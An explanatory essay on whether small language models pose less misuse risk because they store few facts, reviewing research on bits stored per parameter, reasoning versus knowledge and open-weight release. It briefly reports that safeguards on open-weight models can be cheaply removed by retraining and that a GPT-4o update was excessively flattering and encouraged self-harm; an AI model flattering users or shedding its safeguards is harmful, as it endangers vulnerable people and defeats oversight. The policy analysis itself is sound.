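# Stored knowledge, reasoning ability and the misuse risk of small language models

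## What is the argument that small models are safer because they know less?

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that its developer sets by training the model on a very large body of writing. Almost all current language models use a design called the transformer. It had 65 million parameters when its inventors introduced it for machine translation in 2017, according to the University of New Mexico's *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows*. Some models that anyone can download now have more than a trillion. "3B" is short for three billion parameters.

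A small language model cannot hold much specialist knowledge, so some people conclude that it cannot give much help with misuse that requires such knowledge. Their usual example is biological weapons. The argument depends on the difference between holding facts and reasoning well. "Small" has no agreed boundary. Quanta Magazine puts the ceiling for the newer small models at around 10 billion parameters, and some developers reserve the word for 3 billion or fewer. Here it means up to about 30 billion parameters, a size that can run on one consumer machine.

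### Stored facts and supplied text

During training, the model receives text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An automatic procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the parameters come to encode some of what the text contained. They strongly encode statements that recur on thousands of pages but retain little or nothing of details that appear on one or two. Small models lose these rare facts first.

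Stored knowledge is what a model can recall from its parameters alone, without looking anything up. Researchers measure its density in bits per parameter, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), which estimates the size of undisclosed models from the facts they can recall, uses a working range of two to four bits per parameter. Researchers can't simply read the facts off the weights, because most of a model's internal units take part in several features at once.

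A model that lacks a fact often invents a plausible one. For some years Li has asked each new model about Hackergame, a yearly computer-security contest run by a student Linux group at the University of Science and Technology of China. In May 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o recognised the contest but made up the names of its challenges. Nine months later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real challenge names from the 2023 contest.

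Text that a user supplies with the question sits in the model's context window, where the model can consult it directly, unlike the text it was trained on. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, described the difference in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He called the weights a "hazy recollection" of the training text and compared the context window to working memory. A model gives roughly right answers about a book from its weights, but does much better when given the chapter. Patel estimated that the weights of the 70B version of Meta's Llama 3 hold about 0.07 bits for each of the 15 trillion tokens in its training text, while the model keeps about 320 kilobytes of working state for each token in its context, around 35 million times as much. These figures compare storage space, not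 usable facts, but they give an idea of how much detail is lost in training.

Testers make the same distinction between closed-book tests, which require a model to answer from stored knowledge alone, and open-book tests, which supply the relevant text. Retrieval systems use the open-book approach in practice. Software fetches passages from a search engine, a database or local files and gives them to the model along with the question.

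### Reasoning step by step

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each step becomes part of the context for the next. Developers teach this largely by setting problems whose answers a computer can check. Karpathy's review of 2025, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, described how models trained this way learn to break a problem into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth until something works. The method is best suited to contest mathematics and code with tests. Work of this kind is usually called verifiable reasoning.

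Reasoning ability might plausibly take up less room in a model than facts do. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu et al., 2026) describes verifiable reasoning as search, error correction and the combining of steps within a structured space. The same few procedures work for many problems. Facts can't be reused in this way, because learning one museum's founding date doesn't reveal another's.

Small models also benefit from distillation, which means training them on the outputs of a larger model. Ordinary text shows a model only which word came next. Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, points out that a larger model can supply the probability of every possible next word, so each example teaches far more.

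### Why nobody can take back published weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter inputs and outputs, close accounts, and change the model when something goes wrong. For example, OpenAI reverted an April 2025 update to GPT-4o after outside testers found it excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, meaning that its parameters are published for download. People download it more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face, and OpenAI can neither recall the copies nor see how people use them.

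Safeguards also do not reliably stay in place once a user has a model's weights. The user can switch off any external filter and retrain the model so that it no longer refuses. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the think tank's research on AI and biotechnology, says her team found it trivial and cheap to remove safeguards from several capable open-weight models. She also calls these models a central part of the AI ecosystem, because they support open research and let organisations run AI without depending on another company.

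The developer of a hosted model can try to refuse or detect dangerous requests. Once the weights are public, safety depends much more on what the model is able to do, so a lack of knowledge begins to seem like a safeguard.

### Why size looked reassuring

For most of the history of language models, larger models were better at nearly everything, and researchers generally assumed that models with a few billion parameters would fail at hard mathematics and programming. If danger increases with general ability, and ability increases with size, then parameter count is a convenient proxy for risk, because a developer knows the exact number before testing the model.

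Size has become a less reliable guide to capability because capability density, a model's benchmark performance relative to its number of parameters, has risen. Goedecke compares GPT-3, which probably has 175 billion parameters, with a 3B version of Google's Gemma on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice examination. GPT-3 scored about 44%, while Gemma, 58 times smaller, scored about 65%. Researchers have proposed the Densing Law, under which capability per parameter doubles roughly every three and a half months. Li illustrates it with a 7B model from 2026 that matches a 70B model from 2023. That is a tenfold gain in three years, whereas the law predicts about a thousandfold, so the upward trend is more credible than the proposed rate. By its developers' own figures, VibeThinker-3B now matches models hundreds of times its size on contest mathematics but trails them on graduate-level science questions.

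Small models have caught up on reasoning much faster than on facts, which is why people still make a version of the argument that these models are safer because they know less. Some developers now treat strong reasoning with limited stored knowledge as a design goal.

### The small reasoner as a design goal

An early statement comes from Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024). It reported that the company's 3.8B model reasoned about as well as much larger ones but was too small to store much factual knowledge, as its low score on the trivia test TriviaQA showed. The researchers believed a search engine could make up for this, and gave an example of the model using one.

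Karpathy made a similar argument in a July 2024 post that Willison reproduced. He wrote that demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data. Models would therefore have to get larger before they could get smaller, he argued, because it takes a large model to rewrite the raw text into better training material for a small one.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a bold version of the idea at a conference in San Francisco on 2 June 2025 (BigDATAwire, *AI Agents To Drive Scientific Discovery Within a Year, Altman Predicts*, 2025). His ideal was "a very tiny model that has superhuman reasoning capabilities", with a trillion tokens of context and access to every imaginable tool. He said it would not matter whether the model itself contained the relevant knowledge, and he called using language models as databases "sort of ridiculous". He added that OpenAI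 was not about to release such a model.

Later that month Karpathy supplied the name that stuck, the "cognitive core". His post, as *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* quotes it, described a model of a few billion parameters that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". In the interview with Patel he guessed that a good core might need only a billion parameters, and that after about twenty years of progress people could have a productive conversation with it. He wanted to delete most of the memory because he suspects that relying on stored knowledge holds models back. But he thought a model would still need a basic curriculum of facts, though nothing esoteric, because it could not think in its head if it had to look everything up.

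None of these people was arguing about misuse. *A Technique of Pure Reason*, a forum post from the weeks before Karpathy coined his phrase, did conclude that a model is safer if it must fetch its facts from outside, because people can inspect what it fetches and so see what it is thinking about. That benefit depends on somebody monitoring the model's requests, which a person running downloaded weights at home can prevent.

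### The four premises

The argument that small models are safer because they know less does not need them to be weak reasoners. It runs as follows.

1. Facts need parameters. A model can store only so many bits in each one, so a small model holds few facts.
2. Reasoning does not need many parameters, or needs far fewer than facts do.
3. A shortage of facts limits some kinds of misuse, above all the making of biological weapons.
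4. Nobody can supply the missing facts cheaply, either by training the model further or by retrieval.

If all four hold, a small model stays low-risk for that misuse however well it reasons. If the facts a task requires contain *B* bits and a model stores at most *c* bits per parameter, the model needs at least *B*/*c* parameters to store them, and better reasoning doesn't lower that minimum.

The argument concedes that small models reason well, so its case for their safety rests on the other three claims. If reasoning also needed many parameters, small models would be weak at everything, and parameter count would be as good a guide to risk as it ever was. The conclusion is narrow, because it covers only misuse that a lack of facts hinders.

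Two harmless questions show the difference between facts and reasoning. The first asks in which year Hackergame began. A model can't work out the answer, 2014, by reasoning, so it has to have stored it. Li estimates that a founding year could fall anywhere in a span of about 500 years, so storing it takes roughly nine bits, or two to five parameters at the usual density. The second question asks which edition of a contest took place in 2023 if it began in 2014 and has run every year since. A model that has never come across the contest can count to the tenth. Li leaves questions like the second out of the test, along with others that a model can answer by rule, because they measure reasoning and not memory.

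The example also shows a weakness in the argument. If the prompt includes the sentence "Hackergame began in 2014", the first question becomes as easy for a small model as the other. People who rely on missing knowledge as a safeguard have to show that supplying a model with a whole dangerous subject is much harder than supplying one date.

The claim about misuse depends on uplift, meaning how much better a person does a task with a model than with the other resources available, usually the internet. A model that repeats what a search engine would have found provides little uplift. Facts may also not be enough, since laboratory work draws on tacit knowledge, which is practical know-how that is hard to put into words and that people usually learn by doing.

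### Who disputes which premise

All four premises have critics. Li defends the claim that storing facts takes parameters against a popular reading of the Densing Law, which holds that small models are catching up in general and size no longer matters. Goedecke doubts that models can reason without being large, because reasoning may depend on many concrete examples or on broad abstractions that don't fit into a small model.

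Guerra says that getting information out of a model is one small step on a long pathway to misuse, with technical, operational and motivational barriers along the way. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio warn against relying on one of those barriers, tacit knowledge, because they think the simplest routes to biological harm require only foundational laboratory skills. If they are right, access to the information and materials matters a good deal more.

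There are two objections to the claim that nobody can easily supply the missing facts. Microsoft's researchers and Altman both expected search and other tools to stand in for stored knowledge. Casper and colleagues stress that users can train an open-weight model further, both to add harmful capabilities and to remove its safeguards. There is also evidence for the claim. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company used its own best methods to try to make the larger model dangerous through training, and that the result stayed below "High", a danger level in its risk framework, for biological and chemical weapons and for cyberattacks. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered the pretraining data because they thought a model that never learned a dangerous subject would be harder to tamper with than one that had only learned to refuse.

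## How many facts can a model of a given size store?

The claim that facts need parameters starts from a counting argument. A model with *P* parameters of *b* bits each has at most 2^(*bP*) possible states, and each state gives one fixed set of answers. If there are more possible sets of facts than states, some sets have no state that answers them all correctly, whatever the training method.

Take a toy model with two parameters of one bit each. It has four possible states. Three unrelated yes-or-no facts can come out in eight ways, so at least four of the eight are beyond it. The general proof, as *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) gives it, is hardly longer. With *N* questions and *V* possible answers to each, there are V^N possible answer sheets. A model able to learn any of them needs at least that many states:

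2^(bP) ≥ V^N, and therefore bP ≥ N × log₂ V

The right side is the amount of information in the facts, in bits. A 3B model with 16-bit parameters takes up 48 billion bits, or 6 gigabytes, so it cannot hold more than 6 gigabytes of independent facts. The same limit applies to looped models, which run text through the same layers several times, because the repetition adds computation without increasing the number of states the parameters can be in.

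The proof concerns a model that could learn any set of facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) point out in *Physics of Language Models* that a designer who knew the facts in advance could write them into the architecture, so the model would need no trainable parameters to recall them. Experiments on storage therefore mostly use random data, which nobody can build in beforehand.

### What counts as an independent fact

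Facts are independent when knowing some of them does not help to guess the others. A fact that follows from others takes no extra storage, provided the model can work it out. In the invented biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li used, every person works in the city where their employer has its headquarters. The researchers did not count the work city because a model can infer it from the employer and the location of its headquarters.

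Regularities can also reduce the information in a fact without removing all of it. If nine in ten companies on a register have the same legal form and the rest share one other, the form carries about half a bit of information per company on average, instead of a full bit. Real facts have many such patterns, so a million of them usually contain less information than a million random ones.

It is less clear that trained models benefit from overlap between facts. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) turned a table of ten million real companies into triples of company, attribute and value. They trained a 41M model on facts in both directions, from company to legal representative and from representative back to company. It did no better than a model that learned forward facts about one group of companies and reversed facts about another,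 so the overlap didn't help. Learning two companies' longitudes didn't help a model store the difference between them either. Only related attributes of the same company, such as its type and its type code, took less room when stored together.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, found that their models needed less width for symmetric relations, such as being someone's sibling, and for two-step relations, as when "mother of" and "parent of" combine into "grandmother of", than for random facts. This happened only when they tuned the training settings thoroughly. When they adjusted just the learning rate and batch size, as much earlier work had, structured facts needed as much width as random ones. Derivable facts can therefore take less room, but ordinary training may not produce the shorter encoding.

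### Two bits per parameter in synthetic biographies

Trained models store far fewer than the 16 bits per parameter that their number format allows. Allen-Zhu and Li made the most thorough measurements. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and workplace, almost all chosen at random. A birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, or about 16 bits, and a university was one of 300, or about 8 bits. Excluding the name and the predictable workplace, each person's details came to 47.6 bits.

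Software then turned each person's details into short English biographies, using 50 sentence templates for each attribute in random order so that the same facts appeared in different words. The researchers trained models from scratch on these texts alone and scored them only on the tokens that carried facts. A model that gave the correct birth date a probability close to 1 scored the full 16 bits, and one that did no better than guessing scored zero.

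The researchers trained models of many depths and widths, with between 1 million and 500 million parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models at each data size stored between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter. Models stored nearly all the data when it came to 1.8 bits per parameter or less. Changing the number of attributes or the length of the values barely affected the number of bits stored per parameter. Models built like Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's models reached about the same figure, as did a GPT-2 design without its feed-forward layers, where many researchers had thought transformers store facts.

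Repetition mattered much more than design. When each fact appeared 100 times instead of 1,000, the density fell to about 1 bit per parameter. The relevant count is how often a fact appears in any wording, not the number of passes over the training data. A single pass over a large web archive might show a model the capital of the United States a million times.

A fact also has to be usable. To check this, Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models further on questions and answers about half of the people, then asked about the other half. Accuracy fell by a factor of 1.2 in models filled to their limit, but the others could answer from nearly everything they had stored. The biographies had to be worded in varied ways. In earlier work, the same researchers gave each person one fixed biography, and the models could recite the text but answer almost no questions about it.

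People who run a model at home often shrink it by rounding its parameters to fewer bits (quantisation). The models lost almost no facts when rounded to 8 bits, but rounding to 4 bits with a common software package cut the knowledge they stored to about 0.7 bits per parameter. The researchers suggest that building the rounding into training might reduce the loss.

The other result concerns mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. A version with 32 experts per layer used 8.8% of its parameters per token, yet an ordinary model of the same total size stored only 1.3 times as much. A model's capacity for facts therefore depends on its total number of parameters rather than the number it uses per token. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) provides similar evidence from a study of heavily quantised small models that could still write rare words but no longer define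 them. Two mixture-of-experts models in its tests were more resilient than their active parameters would suggest, though the paper presents its explanation as a hypothesis and warns against concluding that larger models are always more robust.

### Random strings, and what 3 billion parameters hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained a model on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries exactly 11 bits, so a string carries 704, and the strings contain no pattern to learn. After training, the researchers calculated how far the model could compress the strings and counted the bits saved as bits stored.

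The total amount stored rose with the number of training strings until it reached a plateau. The plateau grew in proportion to the number of parameters, across models with roughly 100,000 to 20 million of them. It averaged 3.5 bits per parameter for models trained with 16-bit numbers, and the headline figure is about 3.6. Models trained with 32-bit numbers reached 3.8, so doubling the precision increased storage by only 9%. Training does not always find the best use of the parameters, so these figures are a lower limit on what the architecture could store.

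The gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter has no settled explanation. It may come partly from the tasks, since a model trained on biographies has to use some parameters for English sentences, but only the facts in them are counted. Storage per parameter also varies between model families. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a repeat of the random-string test on another set of small transformers, which stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter. Storage again rose roughly linearly with size, so the linear relationship is better established than the number of bits per parameter.

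The same linear relationship has theoretical support for feed-forward modules, which do much of the storing in a transformer. *MLPs are Hebbians* describes a way to build modules that hold a given list of facts, using the internal representations of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model. The number of parameters these modules needed grew as the number of facts times its logarithm. The counting bound requires the same growth rate when the number of possible answers grows with the number of facts.

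At 2 bits per parameter, a 3B model holds 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes, which is an eighth of its 6-gigabyte file. That is enough to store the details of about 126 million of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people, not counting their names, or some 670 million founding years at nine bits each. The table shows how the total changes with the density for a 3B model and for a 30B model, the upper limit for a small model.

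| Bits per parameter | Source of the figure | 3B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Limit of the 16-bit number format | 6 GB | 60 GB |
| 3.6 | Morris and colleagues, random strings | 1.35 GB | 13.5 GB |
| 2 | Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 appearances per fact | 0.75 GB | 7.5 GB |
| 1 | Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 appearances per fact | 0.38 GB | 3.8 GB |
| 0.7 | Allen-Zhu and Li, after rounding to 4 bits | 0.26 GB | 2.6 GB |

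The largest models had about half a billion parameters in the biography tests and about 20 million in the random-string tests, so the figures for 3B and 30B models are extrapolations. Li's estimates of model size are extrapolated in the same way.

### How big a model would need to be to learn Wikidata

Lu and colleagues asked how large a model must be to hold a given set of facts. They trained models of up to half a billion parameters on facts about companies, written as triples, and recorded the largest set that each model could learn with at least 95% accuracy. Capacity rose linearly with model size. A line fitted to models with at most 38 million parameters, not counting the embedding table (the model's lookup list of tokens), correctly predicted the capacity of a model eight times larger.

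They then repeated the exercise with Wikidata, the public database of structured facts behind parts of Wikipedia. It holds about 15 billion triples. By extending the line, they estimated that a model would need 1,000 billion parameters to learn all of them in 100 passes through the data. That is far larger than any small model, and the researchers concluded that developers should let models look such facts up.

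The Wikidata estimate of model size is probably too high for a model with unlimited training. It allows about 67 parameters per triple, which could store about 133 bits at 2 bits each, but a triple whose answer is one of a hundred million possibilities carries only about 27 bits. One reason for the difference is that the estimate assumes 100 passes over the data, while capacity in Lu and colleagues' tests kept rising until about 1,000. But no developer trains on the whole of Wikidata a thousand times, so for a realistic amount of training the Wikidata estimate may be more accurate than one based on 2 bits per parameter.

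### A model whose width grows only with log *N*

In October 2026 Basareh and colleagues challenged the finding that the number of facts a model can store rises in proportion to its parameter count. They argued that earlier researchers had found this because they had trained their models too little and tuned too few settings. They asked how small a transformer could be and still memorise every fact in a list.

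The facts were random triples, such as a made-up equivalent of "Paris, capital of, France". Each list had three relations and 15 to 16,640 entities, giving 45 to 49,920 triples. The models had a single layer. For each list, the researchers searched for the smallest width (the number of values representing each token) that still allowed perfect recall. They ran at least 60 trials of the training settings for each of two learning-rate schedules, on three random seeds. Every training step used the whole list, and a fact could appear up to 40,000 times, 40 times as often as in Allen-Zhu and Li's main experiments.

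The smallest model width that could store a list of facts grew with the logarithm of the list's length. A list of 45 facts needed a width of about 3, and a list more than a thousand times longer needed only 19. A statistical test rejected the alternatives the researchers tried, including a power law, but the evidence against the power law comes from the longest lists. Up to 6,240 facts, the test could not distinguish a power law from logarithmic growth, and a repeat with the newer OLMo-3 design stopped at that size. Over the whole range, the number of parameters outside the embedding table grew only with the square of the logarithm.

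If this carried over to real models, the argument from stored knowledge would be much weaker, because a small increase in size would let a model hold vastly more facts, and a 3B model might have room for almost anything. Basareh and colleagues suggest that language models may be able to hold much more than earlier measurements implied.

Their own parameter counts point to a different conclusion. In their models every entity had its own row in the embedding table, so the table grew in proportion to the number of facts. The longest list had 16,640 entities and three relations. At a width of 19, the table had about 316,000 parameters and the body had 4,617.

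| Facts | Smallest width | Share of parameters in the embedding table | Bits per body parameter | Bits per parameter, all counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 25% | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 780 | 9.0 | 68% | 5.7 | 1.80 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | 92% | 25.7 | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 99% | 151.6 | 2.18 |

By the counting bound, the body is too small to have held these facts. The longest list contains about 700,000 bits. Even at 32 bits each, the body's 4,617 parameters hold fewer than 150,000 bits, about a fifth of the list, so the rest must be in the table. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) shows how this can work, with a proof in which each entity's row holds the answers to every question about that entity, side by side. The rest of the network only has to select the right part, so it can stay small however long the list becomes.

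With every parameter counted, the models stored between 2.0 and 2.2 bits per parameter on all the lists of 1,560 facts or more. This is consistent with the counting bound and with information being proportional to parameters. Only the proportion between facts and body parameters fails to hold, in a design that gives each entity its own row. The final density is almost the same as Allen-Zhu and Li's, which suggests that 40 times more exposure and much more tuning had little effect on it.

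Basareh and colleagues also tested the effect of restricting the table. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but cut the number of entities from 9,216 to 96, raising the number of relations to match, which left the model few rows in which to store the answers. The smallest sufficient width rose from 6 to 45, and the body grew from about 500 parameters to about 25,000. By their figures, the density was about 2.2 bits per parameter at one extreme and 1.8 at the other. The facts had moved from the table into the body, where they took up about as much room.

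Practical language models are closer to the version with few rows, because their vocabularies are fixed and most names take several tokens. Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies described millions of people with only 3,275 different tokens, so no person had a row of their own where a model could store a birth date. Basareh and colleagues say they did not test whether the logarithmic rule holds with a fixed table. The counting bound implies that the rule must eventually fail as facts are added, because a fixed table and a body that grows with the square of a logarithm would contain fewer bits than the facts.

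The experiment also differed greatly from ordinary training. Its largest model had about 321,000 parameters, roughly one nine-thousandth of a 3B model. Adding layers helped less than adding width. At a width of 8, going from one layer to 16 multiplied the body's parameters by about 16 but the number of facts by less than 7. Deeper models came closer to using up their training budget, so a longer run might narrow the gap between adding layers and adding width.

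### Can the square root of *N* parameters be enough?

Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, proved that a transformer can memorise the answers to *N* inputs with a number of parameters that grows only as the square root of *N*, apart from logarithmic factors, and that it cannot do so with fewer. A hundred times more facts would therefore need only about ten times more parameters. This would contradict the counting bound if each parameter held a fixed number of bits.

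The solution is to use parameters with more digits. The method goes back to *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021), which studied simpler feed-forward networks. The construction first reduces every input to a single number and sorts the inputs into roughly √N groups. For each group, it writes the answers one after another as the digits of one very large integer, which becomes a parameter. Given a question, the network finds the right integer and reads off its digits, a few at each layer, until it reaches the answer.

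To memorise a billion unrelated yes-or-no answers, the construction needs about 32,000 parameters of about 32,000 bits each, leaving out logarithmic factors. Together these hold the billion bits that the counting bound requires, and Kajitsuka and Sato note that their model is as small as possible in bits as well as in parameters. Vardi and colleagues proved that storing *N* answers in fewer than about *N* parameters always requires longer parameters, and that with *B* bits in each, the number needed is about *N*/*B*. At 16 bits each, a billion answers need at least 62.5 million parameters, which is the same as the counting bound.

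Real models cannot use this trick because their parameters have only about 16 bits and they have too few layers to read out the stored facts. The network in the example would need about 32,000 layers, whereas GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, has 48. The proof also requires that different tokens have clearly separated representations. An older theorem shows that without some such assumption, the number of parameters must grow in proportion to *N*. The proof establishes that suitable parameters exist, but not that training would find them.

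The experiments suggest that training does not use all the precision it already has. Morris and colleagues found that models with 32-bit parameters stored only 9% more than models with 16-bit parameters, and Allen-Zhu and Li could cut parameters from 16 bits to 8 without losing facts. If models stored much information in the last digits of their parameters, both changes should have had large effects.

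### Web text fills a model less efficiently

The measured densities come from models trained almost entirely on the tested facts, repeated many times. A model trained on web text sees most facts rarely, mixed in with much other text.

Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with short passages of web text instead of random strings. The models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then increasingly lost the details of particular passages and learned patterns that applied to many. With enough text, a model completed passages from its training data no more often than passages it had never seen, so its successful completions came from general knowledge of language and the world. Most models in use have also trained on far more text than they could memorise.

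Allen-Zhu and Li measured how unwanted training text affects a model's capacity for useful facts. In one experiment, only an eighth of the training tokens described the people the model was supposed to learn. The rest described people drawn from a pool of a hundred million others, most of whom never appeared. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the unwanted text cut the model's capacity for those facts by a factor of 20. If the same loss applied to a 3B model, its capacity would shrink from 0.38 gigabytes to about 19 megabytes. When each useful fact appeared 1,000 times, the factor was only 1.3. Unwanted text that repeated the same few facts did no damage, so the harm came from training on varied text. The web contains both repetitive and varied text, so the loss for a given fact could lie almost anywhere between these extremes.

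Lu and colleagues saw similar effects with real company data. With fewer than about 35 passes through the facts, their models could hardly recall any set accurately. When a model learned two kinds of fact in turn, the later ones overwrote many of the earlier ones, and when it learned them together, it learned the more frequent facts at the expense of the others. All of these effects make rare facts harder for a web-trained model to retain, because they appear only a few times and later text can overwrite them.

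A theoretical ceiling therefore limits what a model can contain but sets no minimum. A 3B model cannot store everything in Wikidata, however it is trained, because 15 billion triples at 27 bits would come to about 50 gigabytes. Two 3B models with the same ceiling may still store very different amounts, depending on which facts their training text repeated. In the experiment with unwanted text, placing a marker at the start of each useful passage reduced the loss from 20 times to 2. The models learned to give more weight to passages with the marker, much as they might learn to favor text from a particular website.

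The ceiling also limits breadth much more than depth. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain about 20 billion words and fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or less than 0.7 bits a word, so they expected a well-trained 7B model to be able to store all of it. The number of bits is a rough judgement, and nobody has measured it. At 0.7 bits a word, a thousand specialist books of 100,000 words each would contain 70 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, they would take up 35 million parameters, little more than 1% of a 3B model. If the estimate of bits per word were ten times too low, the books would still take up only about 12%.

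The counting bound gives some support to the claim that a small model can't know a great deal about everything, but almost none to the claim that it has no room for one specialist subject. A small web-trained model may well lack that subject, but more likely because the relevant facts are rare in its training text and compete with everything else there. Developers can change both by choosing different training text.

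## Do larger models in use actually know more facts?

Larger models know more facts on average. Only testing can show this, because size only sets an upper limit on what a model can store, and ordinary training may leave it holding far less. In 2023, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues tested BLOOM, a family of open models of several sizes. According to Li, accuracy on rare facts rose linearly with the logarithm of model size, so every tenfold increase in parameters added the same number of points. The linear fit accounted for 98% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.98).

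Models from different companies learn from different text, so a gap in knowledge between them may not be due to size. Li's Incompressible Knowledge Probes (April 2026, since revised) checks the pattern across 19 developers.

### Questions in seven tiers of obscurity

The test has 1,400 short factual questions, 200 in each of seven tiers. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote 401 of them. Another 557 come from Wikidata, 345 are about computer scientists listed in publication databases, and 97 are mostly handwritten. Whatever difficulty Li asked for, about 82% of GPT-5's questions fell in the easiest two tiers, presumably because a model can only write questions about facts it has learned.

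Li sorted the questions into seven tiers using six "landmark" models of increasing size. Each question belongs to the tier of the smallest landmark that answers it correctly, and the seventh tier holds the questions that none of the six answered correctly.

| Tier | Smallest landmark model that answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | What is the capital of Norway? |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7B | Who composed the Enigma Variations? |
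| 3 | Qwen 3, 32B | In what year was Hunan Normal University founded? |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235B | In what year was Lawrence Heritage State Park founded? |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, about 1,000B | In what year was the town of Eliot, Maine, founded? |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | In what year was the Museu da Misericórdia founded? |
| 7 | None | In what country is the mountain Tadekho Hill? |

Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller landmark model got them right and a larger one got them wrong. He took this as a sign that the question was ambiguous, and often it probably was. But the rule also removes any question on which a small model really did know more than a large one, so it biases the test towards the result he expected.

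Each model answers each question once, without search, and another model grades the answers. When asked about a computer scientist, a model must give the person's field and one paper, system, institution or colleague for full credit. It earns half a point for the field alone, which it might guess. In the revised version, refusals and wrong answers both score zero. A model's overall score is the average of its seven tier scores.

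### The fitted line

Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Its R² is 0.910, and each tenfold increase in size adds about 15.9 percentage points:

score = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

One row of his results is enough to recover the intercept, 0.242. He lists GPT-5.5 with a score of 82.6% and an estimated size of 4.7 trillion parameters, or 4,700 billion. The logarithm of 4,700 is 3.67, and 0.159 times that is 0.584. Subtracting 0.584 from 0.826 leaves 0.242, the value he gives in an appendix.

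The predicted score is about 32% for a 3B model (logarithm 0.48) and about 64% for a 300B model (logarithm 2.48). Some models of about these sizes score very close to the predictions. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B scored 31.8%, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, with 309 billion parameters, scored 64.6%.

These two scores understate the difference because nearly every model gets the easy tiers right. Llama 3.2 3B correctly answered 95% of the first tier and 88% of the second, but only 31% of the third, 7% of the fourth and 2% of the fifth. MiMo-V2-Flash correctly answered 81% of the fourth tier and 56% of the fifth, so it was at least ten times as likely to be right on these obscure facts.

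Storage grows in direct proportion to parameters, but scores rise only with the logarithm of the parameter count. Li attributes this to web text containing far more rare facts than common ones, so each step toward rarer facts requires several times as much storage as the last.

The tiers also build some of this pattern into the test. The five landmarks of known size run from 0.5B to about 1,000B, a span of 3.3 tenfold steps. If each one answered everything up to its own tier and nothing beyond it, the smallest would score one-seventh and the largest five-sevenths, or about 17 points per tenfold step, close to the 15.9 that Li found. The slope therefore mostly reflects how he spaced the landmarks. The informative result is that dozens of other models, from companies with different training data, fall near the same line, even though Li did not use those models' answers to sort the questions.

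Scores still vary a lot among models of the same size. When Li predicted each open model's size from its score, using a line fitted to the others, half the predictions were within a factor of 1.48 of the actual size, and 86% were within a factor of 3. His 90% band is a factor of 3.2 either way, or about 8 points of score. A good 3B model could therefore know as much as a typical 9B or 10B model, but it would know far less than a typical 300B model.

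The fit also leaves out models whose scores Li judged distorted by constant refusals or later training. In a separate analysis of 100 open models, size alone explained 81% of the variation instead of 91%. One extreme exception was Hermes 3, a retrained model with 405 billion parameters, which scored 45.6%, about what the line predicts for a model with 22 billion.

### What an independent check found

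In *Sanity-Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), researchers posting on the forum LessWrong as Sturb and LawrenceC reran the first version of the study, which subtracted a point for each wrong answer. According to the study's paper, tier scores could fall below zero, but the code raised negative scores to zero, which helped small models because they invent answers more often. The researchers also flagged 131 questions, 9.4% of the set, as ambiguous or wrong. About a quarter of the questions on computer scientists were about somebody who shared a name with another researcher.

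The corrections mostly affected Li's size estimates for closed models. The first version's estimate for GPT-5.5 was 9.7 trillion parameters. The corrected estimate was about 1.5 trillion, which the two researchers also told readers not to trust. The revised paper's estimate is 4.7 trillion, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. In a reply to the post, Li wrote that he had produced the paper, code, dataset and website with AI agents in about four days, without outside review. He accepted that the method could not reliably estimate the size of closed models.

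These problems affect the argument about small models much less. Estimating the size of GPT-5.5 means extending the line past nearly all the data, since only a few open models have a trillion parameters or more. Predicting what a 7B model knows uses the part of the line where there are many models of known size. The corrections changed the estimated size of Qwen 2.5 7B only from 9B to 8B.

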